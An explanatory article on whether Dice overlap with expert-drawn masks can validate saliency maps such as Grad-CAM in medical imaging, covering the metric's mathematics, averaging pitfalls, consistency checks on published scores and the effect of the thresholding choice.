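# Dice Overlap as a Test of Saliency Maps: Can Agreement with Human-Marked Regions Validate an Explanation?

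## Saliency maps, expert-drawn masks and the idea of comparing them

A saliency map, sometimes called an attribution map, is a heatmap that scores each pixel of an image by its supposed importance to a model's output. In medical imaging, researchers often evaluate these maps against a reference mask, the set of pixels that a human expert marked as the lesion, the organ or another relevant region. One common measure is the Dice coefficient, which scores the overlap between two regions from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Dice is a standard measure for medical image segmentation, where the task is to outline a region. A saliency map is meant to explain a prediction, and it is not obvious that Dice also measures how well it does so.

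Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is a convenient running example. Air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and on an X-ray it often shows as a thin dark band along the edge of the lung. The condition can be life-threatening, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest tube to drain the air.

### A network that draws and a network that labels

Two kinds of neural network can help with this diagnosis. A segmentation network predicts which pixels of the X-ray belong to the pneumothorax, and it is trained on images with masks. A classifier outputs the probability that the X-ray shows a pneumothorax anywhere, and it is trained on images labelled yes or no. This training does not reward the classifier for locating the air. If chest tubes predict the label well, the classifier can lower its training error by detecting tubes.

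Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained classifiers and a segmentation network on one public collection of 10,675 chest X-rays. The classifiers were two standard image networks with the final layer replaced by one that gives a yes-or-no answer. The segmentation network was a U-Net, a common design for segmentation, trained directly on the expert masks. They scored the U-Net's output and eight kinds of saliency map made from the classifiers against the same masks, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure treats each pixel's score as a prediction that the pixel lies in the mask and, like Dice, has a maximum of 1. The U-Net reached 0.404, and the saliency maps ranged from 0.024 to 0.224.

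That gap is expected, since the U-Net was trained on masks and the classifiers were not. It counts against saliency maps as a substitute for segmentation. Arun and colleagues note that the maps were not originally designed for that use, but that clinical researchers had begun to use them to find abnormalities. They advise training a detection or segmentation network when the user wants to locate something. Such networks can do this well. The one in *CheXLocNet*, built to output the pneumothorax region, reached a Dice score of 0.82.

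Masks are slow and expensive to draw. The norm in both research and industry is therefore to train a classifier on labels and then apply a saliency method, according to *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021).

### How a classifier yields a heatmap

A probability alone gives a radiologist little to check. Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, point out that a radiologist can most easily confirm or reject a suspected pneumothorax when the software also shows its location. A saliency map provides a location without requiring the classifier to be retrained. If the map highlights only a chest tube, the radiologist has a reason to discard the prediction.

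Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most widely used saliency methods in radiology. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016). The sizes in the steps below come from a chest X-ray classifier described in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026). The classifier takes 320 × 320 pixel images and gives a score for each of 14 findings, including pneumothorax.

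1. The X-ray passes through the network's convolutional layers, which are banks of filters that respond to local patterns. The last of these layers produces 1,024 feature maps. Each feature map, Aₖ, is a 10 × 10 grid of numbers for how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its patterns are abstract enough to matter for the diagnosis and still have a position, which fully connected layers lose.
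2. The software computes the gradient of the pneumothorax score y with respect to every cell of every feature map, that is, how much y would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. Averaging these gradients over the 100 cells of a map gives the map a single weight: αₖ = (1/100) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Each feature map is multiplied by its weight, and the sum of the results, Σ αₖAₖ, is a single 10 × 10 grid.
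4. Negative values in that grid become zero.
5. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of neighbouring cells, enlarges the grid to 320 × 320 so that it can lie over the X-ray.

To illustrate the middle steps, suppose there were only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.3. A cell where the maps have values 4 and 2 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.4 and appears warm. A cell where they have values 1 and 3 gets −0.4, which step 4 turns into 0.

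Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want only features that raise the score for the target class. They reason that negative cells probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired object. Dropping the negative values also removes evidence against a pneumothorax from the map.

Enlargement matters more for any comparison with a mask. The finished heatmap has 102,400 pixels, but they are all calculated from 100 numbers, each representing a tile 32 pixels wide. Typical hospital images require even more enlargement. Saporta and colleagues describe 14 × 14 Grad-CAM grids enlarged to about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, so that each cell covers about 143 pixels in each direction. They suspect that this coarseness partly explains why the maps fit expert outlines badly. A thin band of air along the lung is about the hardest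 shape to represent on such a grid.

Chapagai and colleagues show that when a classifier only averages each feature map and adds up the averages with fixed weights, as this one does, the Grad-CAM map is a spatial rearrangement of the class score. Before step 4, the map's 100 cells sum exactly to the score minus a constant. But these cells belong to the last feature maps, and each depends on an area of the X-ray much wider than the tile beneath it. The enlargement in step 5 does not account for this.

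Other methods work directly on the input pixels. A plain gradient map (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, 2013) scores each pixel by the size of the gradient of the class score at that pixel, so a pixel ranks high when a small change to it would change the class score a lot. The integrated gradients method (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 2017) integrates the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image, usually black, to the actual image and multiplies the result by each pixel's difference from the baseline. The pixel scores then sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. An occlusion map, as in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), is made by covering one part of the image at a time and recording how the classifier's output changes.

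These methods define importance differently, so two maps of one prediction can disagree even when both are computed correctly. A definition can also be a poor fit for a particular finding. With a black baseline, integrated gradients tend to give small scores to pixels that are already nearly black, which is a problem when the finding is a dark pocket of air.

### Why researchers reach for masks

A researcher can check a classifier's predictions against labels but has no equivalent for checking a saliency map, because no dataset lists the pixels that a given network used. Writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that if people understood a model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) had raised a related problem. When a map looks wrong, the fault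 may lie with the model or with the method that made the map, and they could think of no empirical test that told the two apart. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) raises the same problem, and then runs an evaluation on medical images that come with masks.

The comparison is appealing because hospitals and research groups have already paid for masks to train and grade segmentation networks. The collection that Arun and colleagues used has pneumothorax masks. For CheXlocalize, Saporta and colleagues had radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and other public collections offer rectangular boxes. For eye disease, IDRiD provides retinal photographs with expert outlines of small haemorrhages and other lesions. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*,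 used IDRiD because the field has no accepted standard for judging an explanation and because experts differ in their opinions of heatmaps. Their maps had a mean Dice of about 0.13 against the combined lesion mask.

A score of this kind also improves on earlier practice. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021. Of the 179 studies that used some explanation method, only one formally measured the quality of its explanations.

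There was a precedent in general computer vision too. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues turned their gradient maps into object outlines and entered them in a contest for locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was, as they said, a respectable result for a network trained on image labels alone. But the contest scored only how well the object was located, not whether the outlines showed what the network had used to identify it. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the field of deriving masks from a classifier, which aims for accurate masks, from the field of explaining the classifier, which aims to find the real basis of its decision. An accurate mask and the real basis of the decision can differ even for ordinary photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues considered scoring maps by the share of attribution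 inside a human-drawn box and gave the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where their method also highlighted the leaf. The leaf is outside the box, yet it may well have helped the network to recognise the butterfly.

### Three claims behind one score

Suppose a researcher compares the Grad-CAM map for a pneumothorax prediction with a radiologist's outline and gets a Dice coefficient of 0.6. People may cite that number to support three different claims.

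The most modest claim is that the map highlights the lesion. This is a claim about localization, the spatial agreement between a saliency map and a reference mask, and anyone with the two regions can check it without knowing how the classifier works. Current maps are mediocre at localization. Chapagai and colleagues counted how often the map's highest-valued pixel fell inside the reference region, using 520 chest X-ray findings that separate radiologists had also located. Grad-CAM's hit rate was at most 57.5%, depending on the network, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. A classifier can also label images accurately and still produce poorly placed maps. The one that Saporta and colleagues tested was nearly perfect at telling whether an X-ray showed tubes, pacemakers or other devices (an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect), but its maps overlapped the outlines of those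 devices with a mean intersection over union of only 0.163.

A stronger claim is that the map shows what the model used. This claim is about how the map relates to the network, and the radiologist who drew the outline had access to neither.

The most ambitious claim is that the model's reasoning is sound. For a pneumothorax, this means that the prediction depends on the air in the chest and not on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't the medical finding itself. This claim is about the network and medicine, so its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone has made a saliency map.

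An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model's output depends on, and its plausibility is how well it agrees with what a human expects or would have marked. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers often conflated the two, which they considered dangerous because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may lead people to trust a model without good reason. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines faithfulness strictly for images, requiring a map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no other region.

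A saliency map can be faithful to the classifier and still overlap very little with an expert's mask. On some of their X-rays, Wollek and colleagues saw both of their saliency methods highlight a chest tube or another confounder instead of the pneumothorax. If the classifier did depend on the tube, such a map is faithful and useful to the radiologist, but its overlap with the pneumothorax mask would still be close to zero.

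A low overlap score is therefore hard to interpret. Saporta and colleagues describe three possible explanations when a classifier labels every image correctly. The classifier may depend on a confounder that the map correctly exposes. It may depend on the right region while the saliency method misrepresents this, which they call the "nightmare scenario" because a hospital might then reject a good model. Or both the model and the method may be at fault. The score does not distinguish between these cases. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports such a case, a tumour classifier with high accuracy but weak Grad-CAM localization, and does not conclude from the weak overlap that anything outside the tumour contributed to the predictions. It measures faithfulness separately, by removing or restoring parts of the image and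 recording how the classifier's output changes.

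## The Dice coefficient and why it can grade a segmentation

Let A be the region that a network predicts and B the reference mask, and let |A| and |B| be their areas in pixels. The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas:

D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, is the shared area divided by the area that either region covers:

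J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a mask has 100 pixels, a prediction has 120, and the two share 80. Dice is then 160/220 = 0.727. The two regions together cover 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 pixels, so the IoU is 80/140 = 0.571.

### One formula under several names

A segmentation is a yes-or-no decision about every pixel, so the usual counts for a classifier apply to it. In the example, the 80 shared pixels are true positives (TP). The other 40 pixels of the prediction are false positives (FP), and the 20 mask pixels that it missed are false negatives (FN). The prediction's area is TP + FP and the mask's area is TP + FN, which gives

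D = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

This is also the F1 score, a standard grade for classifiers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the prediction that is correct, P = TP/(TP + FP)) and recall (the share of the mask that the prediction covers, R = TP/(TP + FN)). Written out, it is

F1 = 2 / (1/P + 1/R) = 2 / ((TP + FP)/TP + (TP + FN)/TP) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the example, precision is 0.667 and recall is 0.8, and their harmonic mean is again 0.727. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so high recall alone does not produce a high Dice score. A prediction that covers an entire 320 × 320 image has perfect recall, but its Dice against the 100-pixel mask is only 0.002.

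The link with IoU follows from the fact that |A| + |B| counts the shared pixels twice, so that |A| + |B| = |A ∪ B| + |A ∩ B|. Putting this into the Dice formula and dividing top and bottom by |A ∪ B| gives

D = 2J / (1 + J), and in reverse J = D / (2 − D)

*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), an illustrated catalogue of pitfalls in grading image analysis, gives the same two conversions. Dice is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. The gap is widest, at 0.17, when the IoU is about 0.41. For very poor overlaps, Dice is almost double the IoU, so reporting Dice makes a weak result look better.

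For any one image, Dice and IoU rank predictions in the same order. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* that reporting both adds no information. Because these scores have many names, such duplication can go unnoticed. They note that the organizers of three out of 138 biomedical image analysis competitions unknowingly ranked entrants on two versions of the same metric.

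### From species counts to brain scans

The ecologist Lee Raymond Dice published the formula in 1945 as a measure of how often two species occur together. In his use, the shared area was the number of samples that contained both species, and the two areas were the numbers of samples that contained each. Samples with neither species did not count. The Danish botanist Thorvald Sørensen independently arrived at the same formula in 1948 while comparing the vegetation of different sites by the species they shared, so it is also called the Dice–Sørensen coefficient.

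Medical imaging applies the coefficient to pixels instead of samples. Zijdenbos, Dawant and colleagues used it in 1994 to assess outlines of white matter lesions in magnetic resonance images of the brain. It has since become by far the most widely used metric in medical image analysis, according to *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, which draws on a survey of the field's competitions. Its popularity is partly due to habit. When Reinke and colleagues asked the organisers of competitions held between 2018 and 2022 why they had chosen their metrics, the reason was common practice in 24% of the competitions.

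### Why it suits the task

Most of a medical image is background, so a network can label most of the pixels correctly without any skill. On a 320 × 320 X-ray with a 100-pixel mask, a network that marks nothing labels about 99.90% of the pixels correctly. The prediction in the worked example gets about 99.94% right. Accuracy barely separates the two, whereas their Dice scores are 0 and 0.727. Dice separates them because its formula leaves out true negatives, the background pixels outside both regions. If the X-ray had a wider black margin, both accuracies would rise and both Dice scores would stay the same.

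The other reason is that the mask is the output the developer asked for. A segmentation network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the pneumothorax, and a cutoff, often 0.5, turns the probabilities into a region. The test compares that region with an expert mask like those in the training data. If the region is right, the network has done its job, whether it responded to the darkness of the air pocket or to the thin line at the edge of the lung. A heatmap offered as an explanation, by contrast, is meant to show how the classifier reached its answer.

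The first of Reinke and colleagues' three main groups of pitfalls is choosing a metric from the wrong problem category. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, covers four categories: labelling whole images, segmenting regions, detecting objects and segmenting each object separately. Grading an explanation is not one of them. Dice's good standing in segmentation is therefore no evidence that it can grade explanations, though it might still be useful for that.

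### Where it fails even in segmentation

Both groups warn against using Dice without considering the size of the target. Suppose a network predicts a square of the right size but places it one pixel too far to the right. If the square is n pixels wide, the shared area is n(n − 1) and each region has area n², so D = (n − 1)/n.

| Side of square (pixels) | Dice after a one-pixel shift | IoU after the same shift |
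|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The error is the same in each row, and it may be no larger than the uncertainty in the expert's outline. A small shift can also lower Dice a lot for thin shapes, even when their area is large. If a pneumothorax appears as a straight band 3 pixels wide and 100 long, a one-pixel shift across its width lowers Dice to 0.67. A square of the same area would score about 0.94 after a one-pixel shift parallel to one side.

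Dice also penalizes a prediction that is too small more than one that is too large by the same margin. For a 10 × 10 mask, a prediction one pixel too small on every side is an 8 × 8 square and scores 0.78, while one that is a pixel too large on every side scores 0.82. Reinke and colleagues point out that the direction of the error can matter a great deal in radiotherapy, where it determines whether the treated region is too small or too large.

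The position of an error does not affect the score. If a prediction misses ten pixels of the 10 × 10 mask, Dice is 0.947 whether those pixels form one straight edge or a notch that reaches the centre. If the regions do not overlap, Dice is 0, whether the prediction lies just beside the lesion or in the other lung. Researchers therefore often add a measure of the distance between outlines. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. The normalized surface distance is the share of the two outlines that lies within a chosen tolerance of each other, so it can allow for small disagreements between annotators. But these measures can also miss errors. In one illustration by Reinke and colleagues, a prediction with a hole in the middle receives a perfect normalized surface distance.

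Another problem arises when an image contains several lesions, because Dice counts pixels rather than lesions. Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 1,000 pixels and three of 20 pixels each. A network that outlines the large tumour perfectly but misses the other three scores 0.97. A network that finds all four, outlining the small ones perfectly but covering only half of the large one, scores 0.69. The second result may well be more useful to a doctor who needs to know whether the cancer has spread. Reinke and colleagues give cancer monitoring as a case where pixel-based scores can fail to reflect an increase in the number of lesions, with serious consequences for the patient.

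Dice is also hard to apply to healthy images. If the mask is empty and the network correctly marks nothing, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. If the network marks even one pixel, Dice is 0, the same as for a prediction that covers half the image. Researchers must choose how to score the undefined case, and their choice can change the results considerably. One convention is to score it as 1. *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2020) argues against this because an algorithm that always predicts an empty region would then earn an average Dice equal to the share of empty slices. With 40% of slices empty, it would score 0.40 without ever finding a lesion. The paper instead leaves undefined cases out of the average. This makes its Dice scores lower than those in earlier work, although its baseline matched the earlier results under the old convention. However, leaving these cases out means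 the network gets no credit for correctly marking nothing on a healthy slice, but still gets a 0 for a false alarm.

### How averages mislead

Papers usually report one Dice score for a whole test set, and there are several ways to calculate it. Suppose a network finds 9,500 pixels of a 10,000-pixel lesion and also marks 500 pixels outside it, for a Dice of 0.95. On a second image, it misses a 100-pixel lesion completely and marks nothing, for a Dice of 0. The mean of the two scores is 0.475. Pooling the pixels of both images before applying the formula gives 0.945, so the missed lesion barely lowers the score. Reinke and colleagues found that TorchMetrics, a popular software library, pooled pixels this way by default.

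A mean over images can also mislead when one patient contributes far more images than the others. If the network does well on that patient, the mean will be high even if the results for everyone else are poor. Reinke and colleagues give an example in which separate averages for each patient reveal this difference.

Averaging Dice over classes is especially risky when the lesion is small, if the background is counted as a class. Suppose a 320 × 320 image has a 1,000-pixel lesion, and a 1,000-pixel prediction misses it entirely. The lesion's Dice is 0, but the background's is 0.99 because the background regions of the mask and the prediction are almost identical. The average is 0.495, which looks like a moderate success. IoU has the same problem, with 0 for the lesion, 0.98 for the background and an average of 0.49.

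Averaging over classes is legitimate and common when an image has several tissue types. *Segmentation of histological images and fibrosis identification with a convolutional neural network* (2018) averages the class scores within each image and then averages over 48 test images, and it also reports a mean for each class. *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* leaves out the background when it averages IoU over classes. Readers need to know which of these choices a paper made, because they can't tell from the final number.

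### A check on published scores

If a paper reports both mean Dice and mean IoU, a reader can test whether the two are compatible without seeing any of the images. For a single image, D = 2J/(1 + J) exactly. This curve bends downwards, so the average of several points on it can't lie above the curve. It also never falls below the straight line D = J. For means over the same images, it follows that

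mean J ≤ mean D ≤ 2 · mean J / (1 + mean J)

For example, two images with IoUs of 0.2 and 0.8 have Dice scores of 0.333 and 0.889. Their mean IoU is 0.5, so their mean Dice can be at most 0.667, and it is actually 0.611. Mean Dice reaches its upper limit when all images have the same IoU, and its lower limit when every image scores either 0 or 1. The inequality also holds for averages over classes, as long as both scores use the same weights, and the exact formula holds for pooled scores.

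The check also allows rough comparisons between papers. For instance, Saporta and colleagues report a mean IoU of 0.163 for saliency maps of medical devices, which corresponds to a mean Dice between 0.163 and 0.280.

The table below applies the check to two published sets of saliency scores. *Rethinking Gradient Weight's Influence over Saliency Map Estimation* (Fahim, Saqib and colleagues, 2022) compared its own saliency method with nine others on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of ordinary photographs with object masks. *ACAT* (Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared five methods on 50 lung CT scans with expert masks of COVID-19 findings. The last column gives the highest mean Dice that the reported IoU allows.

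| Source and method | Reported IoU | Reported Dice | Highest possible mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahim and colleagues, Grad-CAM | 0.0823 | 0.2822 | 0.152 |
| Fahim and colleagues, their own method | 0.1321 | 0.4321 | 0.233 |
| Fontanella and colleagues, Grad-CAM | 0.4998 | 0.5024 | 0.666 |
| Fontanella and colleagues, their own method | 0.5203 | 0.5372 | 0.684 |

The scores that Fahim and colleagues report can't both be means of the standard formulas over the same regions. A mean Dice of 0.2822 requires a mean IoU of at least 0.164, twice the value in their table. For all ten methods, the reported IoU is between 47% and 62% of the lowest possible value. An error that consistent suggests a systematic cause, such as different thresholds for the two scores or a mistake in one formula. Fahim and colleagues don't state the threshold or how they averaged the scores, so the cause remains unknown.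 Their own method still ranks first on both measures, but neither column is safe to compare with results from other papers.

The scores from Fontanella and colleagues pass the check, but their mean Dice and IoU are oddly close. For Grad-CAM, the mean IoU is 0.4998, which on a single image would mean a Dice of 0.666, but the mean Dice is only 0.5024. The two means can be this close only if nearly all the individual scores are close to 0 or 1. The maps might have matched half of the scans almost perfectly and missed the rest, but that is hard to believe for all five methods.

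A more likely explanation is that each score averages a near-perfect score for the background and a near-zero score for the lesion. This is an inference, because Fontanella and colleagues don't say whether they included the background, but the arithmetic supports it. If lesion and background had equal weight and the scans were similar, the Grad-CAM figures would imply an IoU of about 0.003 for the lesion and 0.996 for the background. The figures for the plain gradient map, 0.5022 and 0.5071, would imply about 0.008 and 0.996. The background IoU should be nearly the same for both maps, since each was cut to the same number of pixels as the mask. Scoring empty slices as 1 could produce a similar pattern, but only if almost exactly half of the slices were empty.

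If the background explanation is right, the best method's Dice for the lesion itself would be roughly 0.08, not 0.54. The methods would probably still rank in the same order, because the background adds almost the same amount to every score. But it would be badly wrong to read 0.54 as meaning that the maps covered about half of the diseased tissue.

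## Turning a heatmap into a region: the choice of threshold

Dice compares two regions, but a saliency map gives every pixel a score, so researchers must choose a threshold that determines which pixels count as highlighted before they can compute a Dice coefficient. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, describe the common practice of converting the map to a binary region and scoring that region against an object mask.

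A segmentation network outputs probabilities, so a cutoff of 0.5 has a plain meaning. In a saliency map, after the usual rescaling, a score of 0.5 is half of the map's highest score rather than a probability.

### One heatmap, six Dice scores

The grid below is an invented heatmap of 25 pixels. The six bold numbers lie inside the reference mask.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
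| 2 | 0 | **3** | **8** | **7** | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | **11** | **20** | **9** | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher keeps every pixel whose value is at least half the maximum. The threshold is 10, so only the pixels with values 20 and 11 remain. Both are in the mask, so Dice is 2 × 2/(2 + 6) = 0.50.

Another researcher cuts at the mean plus one standard deviation. The mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 4.88, so the cut is 8.08. The 20, the 11 and both 9s remain. Three of the four are in the mask, and Dice is 2 × 3/(4 + 6) = 0.60.

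A third threshold keeps the top 20% of pixels. This adds the pixel with value 8, which is also in the mask, so Dice is 2 × 4/(5 + 6) = 0.73.

The table adds three more rules, which the rest of this section explains.

| Rule | Pixels kept | Kept pixels in the mask | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the maximum | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 4 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Top 20% | 5 | 4 | 0.73 |
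| Otsu's method | 7 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Same area as the mask | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Best cut for this image | 8 | 6 | 0.86 |

Every row uses the same heatmap and the same mask. A reader who saw a score of 0.50 in one paper and 0.86 in another could easily conclude that the second explanation was much better.

### Rules that work without the mask

The half-of-maximum rule is an example of a fixed fraction. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) used it in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* to compare Grad-CAM maps with object masks in ordinary photographs. If the researcher chooses the fraction before looking at the scores, the mask has no influence on the region. The weakness is that the cut depends on a single pixel, the hottest one. If the 20 in the grid were a 30, the cut would rise to 15 and only one pixel would remain. Dice would then fall from 0.50 to 0.29, even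 though the map had become hotter inside the lesion.

Setting the threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation uses every pixel and also doesn't use the mask. If the scores followed a bell curve, this rule would keep about 16% of the image. Most heatmaps don't follow one, so the share can be anything up to half. The threshold also depends on how much empty background the image has. Adding a border of zeros one pixel wide to the grid would lower the threshold from 8.08 to 5.47, leave seven pixels in the region, and raise Dice from 0.60 to 0.77. A wider black margin around an X-ray can therefore change the score, although it has no effect on Dice in segmentation.

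The top k per cent rule fixes the size of the region in advance. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, used it to compare Grad-CAM maps of a scene classifier with maps of where people looked, or which areas they outlined, when they sorted the same pictures. They kept only the 5% of each map's area with the most weight, partly because earlier work had found areas of this size best for telling human maps from network maps. In addition, for some photographs of single objects, people's gaze had covered only 5.3% of the image, so a larger region would have included places where nobody had looked.

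Their k therefore came partly from the human data. The same thing happens in medical imaging if a researcher keeps the top 5% of pixels because lesions typically fill about 5% of the image. This leak is mild, since it reveals only the average lesion size and nothing about the individual patient. But a fixed percentage fits unusual lesions poorly. If the mask covers 1% of the image and the rule keeps 5%, the Dice score can't exceed 2 × 1/(1 + 5) = 0.33, even when the map ranks every lesion pixel first.

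Tied pixel values cause another problem. Software often implements "top 10%" as every pixel at or above the 90th percentile. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. If more than 90% of a map is zero, the 90th percentile is also zero, and the rule marks the whole image.

Otsu's method, which Nobuyuki Otsu published in 1979, looks for the cut that best separates the scores into a low group and a high group. It works as follows:

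1. Count how many pixels have each score.
2. For each possible cut, calculate the share of pixels below it (w₀) and above it (w₁), and the mean score of each group (μ₀ and μ₁).
3. Calculate the between-group variance, w₀w₁(μ₀ − μ₁)².
4. Choose the cut for which this variance is largest.

Because the total variance of the scores is fixed, the cut that maximizes the variance between the two groups also makes each group as uniform as possible. In the grid, keeping seven pixels gives groups with means of 10 and 0.56 and a between-group variance of 0.72 × 0.28 × 9.44² = 17.98. Keeping six gives 17.61 and keeping eight gives 16.52, so the method keeps seven.

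Otsu's method adapts the threshold to each image without using the mask. It works best when the scores form two clear clusters with a valley between them, and badly when the object is small. If the scores rise gradually from a large, low-scoring background to a single peak, there is no valley, and the method does even worse if the lesion is also small.

All of these rules except top k per cent also depend on the contrast of the map. Squaring every score in the grid makes hot spots stand out more but leaves the pixels in the same order. The top 20% are therefore the same pixels, and their Dice is still 0.73. Dice falls from 0.50 to 0.29 with half of the maximum, from 0.60 to 0.50 with the mean plus one standard deviation, and from 0.77 to 0.29 with Otsu's method, which now keeps only the hottest pixel. Saliency methods differ a good deal in contrast, so a difference in Dice between two of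 them can come mostly from contrast rather than from which part of the image each one highlights.

### The best cut in theory

Dice has the same formula as the F1 score. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 the classifier can reach. Calibrated probabilities match the actual frequencies, so 30% of all pixels with a probability of 0.3 are in the mask.

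Let T be the expected number of mask pixels in the region so far, and S the sum of the region's area and the mask's area, so that the score is F = 2T/S. Adding a pixel that has probability s of being in the mask changes the score to 2(T + s)/(S + 1), which is higher than F when s is greater than T/S, or F/2. The best region therefore includes every pixel whose probability is above half of the final score. If the best possible Dice is 0.6, the threshold should be 0.3. It should never be above 0.5, since Dice can't exceed 1.

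Whether a pixel belongs in the best region therefore depends on the other pixels. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. The item counts as positive if that is the highest probability in the batch. But if there are many other items, all with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is close to 1/3, so the item is left out.

Saliency scores don't meet the condition of the proof because they don't estimate the probability that a pixel lies in the mask. A rescaled Grad-CAM map has a pixel with a score of 1 on practically every X-ray, including those of healthy lungs, where the probability of pneumothorax should be near 0 everywhere.

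Lipton and colleagues also proved a version for scores that are not probabilities. In this version, the best region includes the pixels with a given score if the ratio of mask pixels to background pixels among them is at least the best achievable IoU. The rule is little help without masks, which are needed to compute the ratio. It also doesn't always produce a single threshold. If a classifier relies on chest tubes, the hottest pixels may mostly lie on tubes and the moderately warm ones on the pneumothorax. The region with the best Dice would then leave out the hottest pixels, which matter most to the prediction.

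A researcher could use annotated images to convert saliency scores into calibrated probabilities. The half-of-F1 rule would then apply, but the Dice coefficient would measure the performance of a lesion detector built from the saliency map, not how well the original map explains the classifier.

### Rules that use masks

A common compromise is to tune the threshold on validation data. The researcher tries many thresholds on a separate set of annotated images, picks the one with the highest mean Dice and applies it unchanged to the test images. The test masks don't influence the threshold, but the validation masks add information about how large lesions usually are and how widely the saliency method usually spreads its scores. This is fair as long as no patient appears in both sets, and developers of segmentation networks often do the same. But the result depends on the validation masks as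 well as the saliency map, so a hospital that has only the classifier can't reproduce it.

A stronger leak occurs when the researcher matches the area of the region to the mask of each test image. If the mask has 6 pixels, the rule keeps the 6 hottest pixels. Fontanella and colleagues did this with their lung CT scans. Because the two regions have the same area, the highlighted region includes one background pixel for every lesion pixel it misses, so precision, recall and Dice are all equal. The score then doesn't reflect errors of size. A map that is warm over the whole lung gets the same Dice as one that is warm only over the lesion if their hottest pixels are the same.

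There is a good argument for using area matching to compare methods, because every map keeps the same number of pixels. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) used it in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, on small artificial images where they knew which objects the classifier relied on. They call the choice intuitive but say it can be arbitrary. In an appendix, they conclude that IoU is sensitive to the amount of thresholding, because the IoU between one integrated gradients map and the relevant object varied considerably with the number of pixels kept.

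That sweep covers a single map, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is. The effect can be large even for a map that can't be improved. Suppose an object has 247 pixels, and they are the 247 hottest pixels in the map. Keeping the hottest 247 pixels gives an IoU of 1. Keeping half or twice as many gives an IoU of about 0.5 and a Dice of about 0.67.

The strongest leak comes from choosing the threshold for each test image by checking which candidate gives the highest overlap with the true mask. The choice then depends on the mask's location as well as its size. In the grid, the best threshold keeps all values of 3 or more, which no one could have known without seeing the mask. This includes the weakly highlighted 3 at the corner of the lesion, and Dice reaches 0.86.

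Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, used this rule on MRI scans of brain tumours. For each test scan and each saliency method, they tried thresholds from the 70th to the 97th percentile and kept the one with the highest Dice against the true mask. They then removed patches smaller than 50 pixels and filled small gaps. The best thresholds ranged from the 71st to the 96th percentile, so the highlighted region could cover between about 4% and 29% of the image.

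| Saliency method | Mean Dice | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.384 | 0.259 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.157 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.236 | 0.155 |

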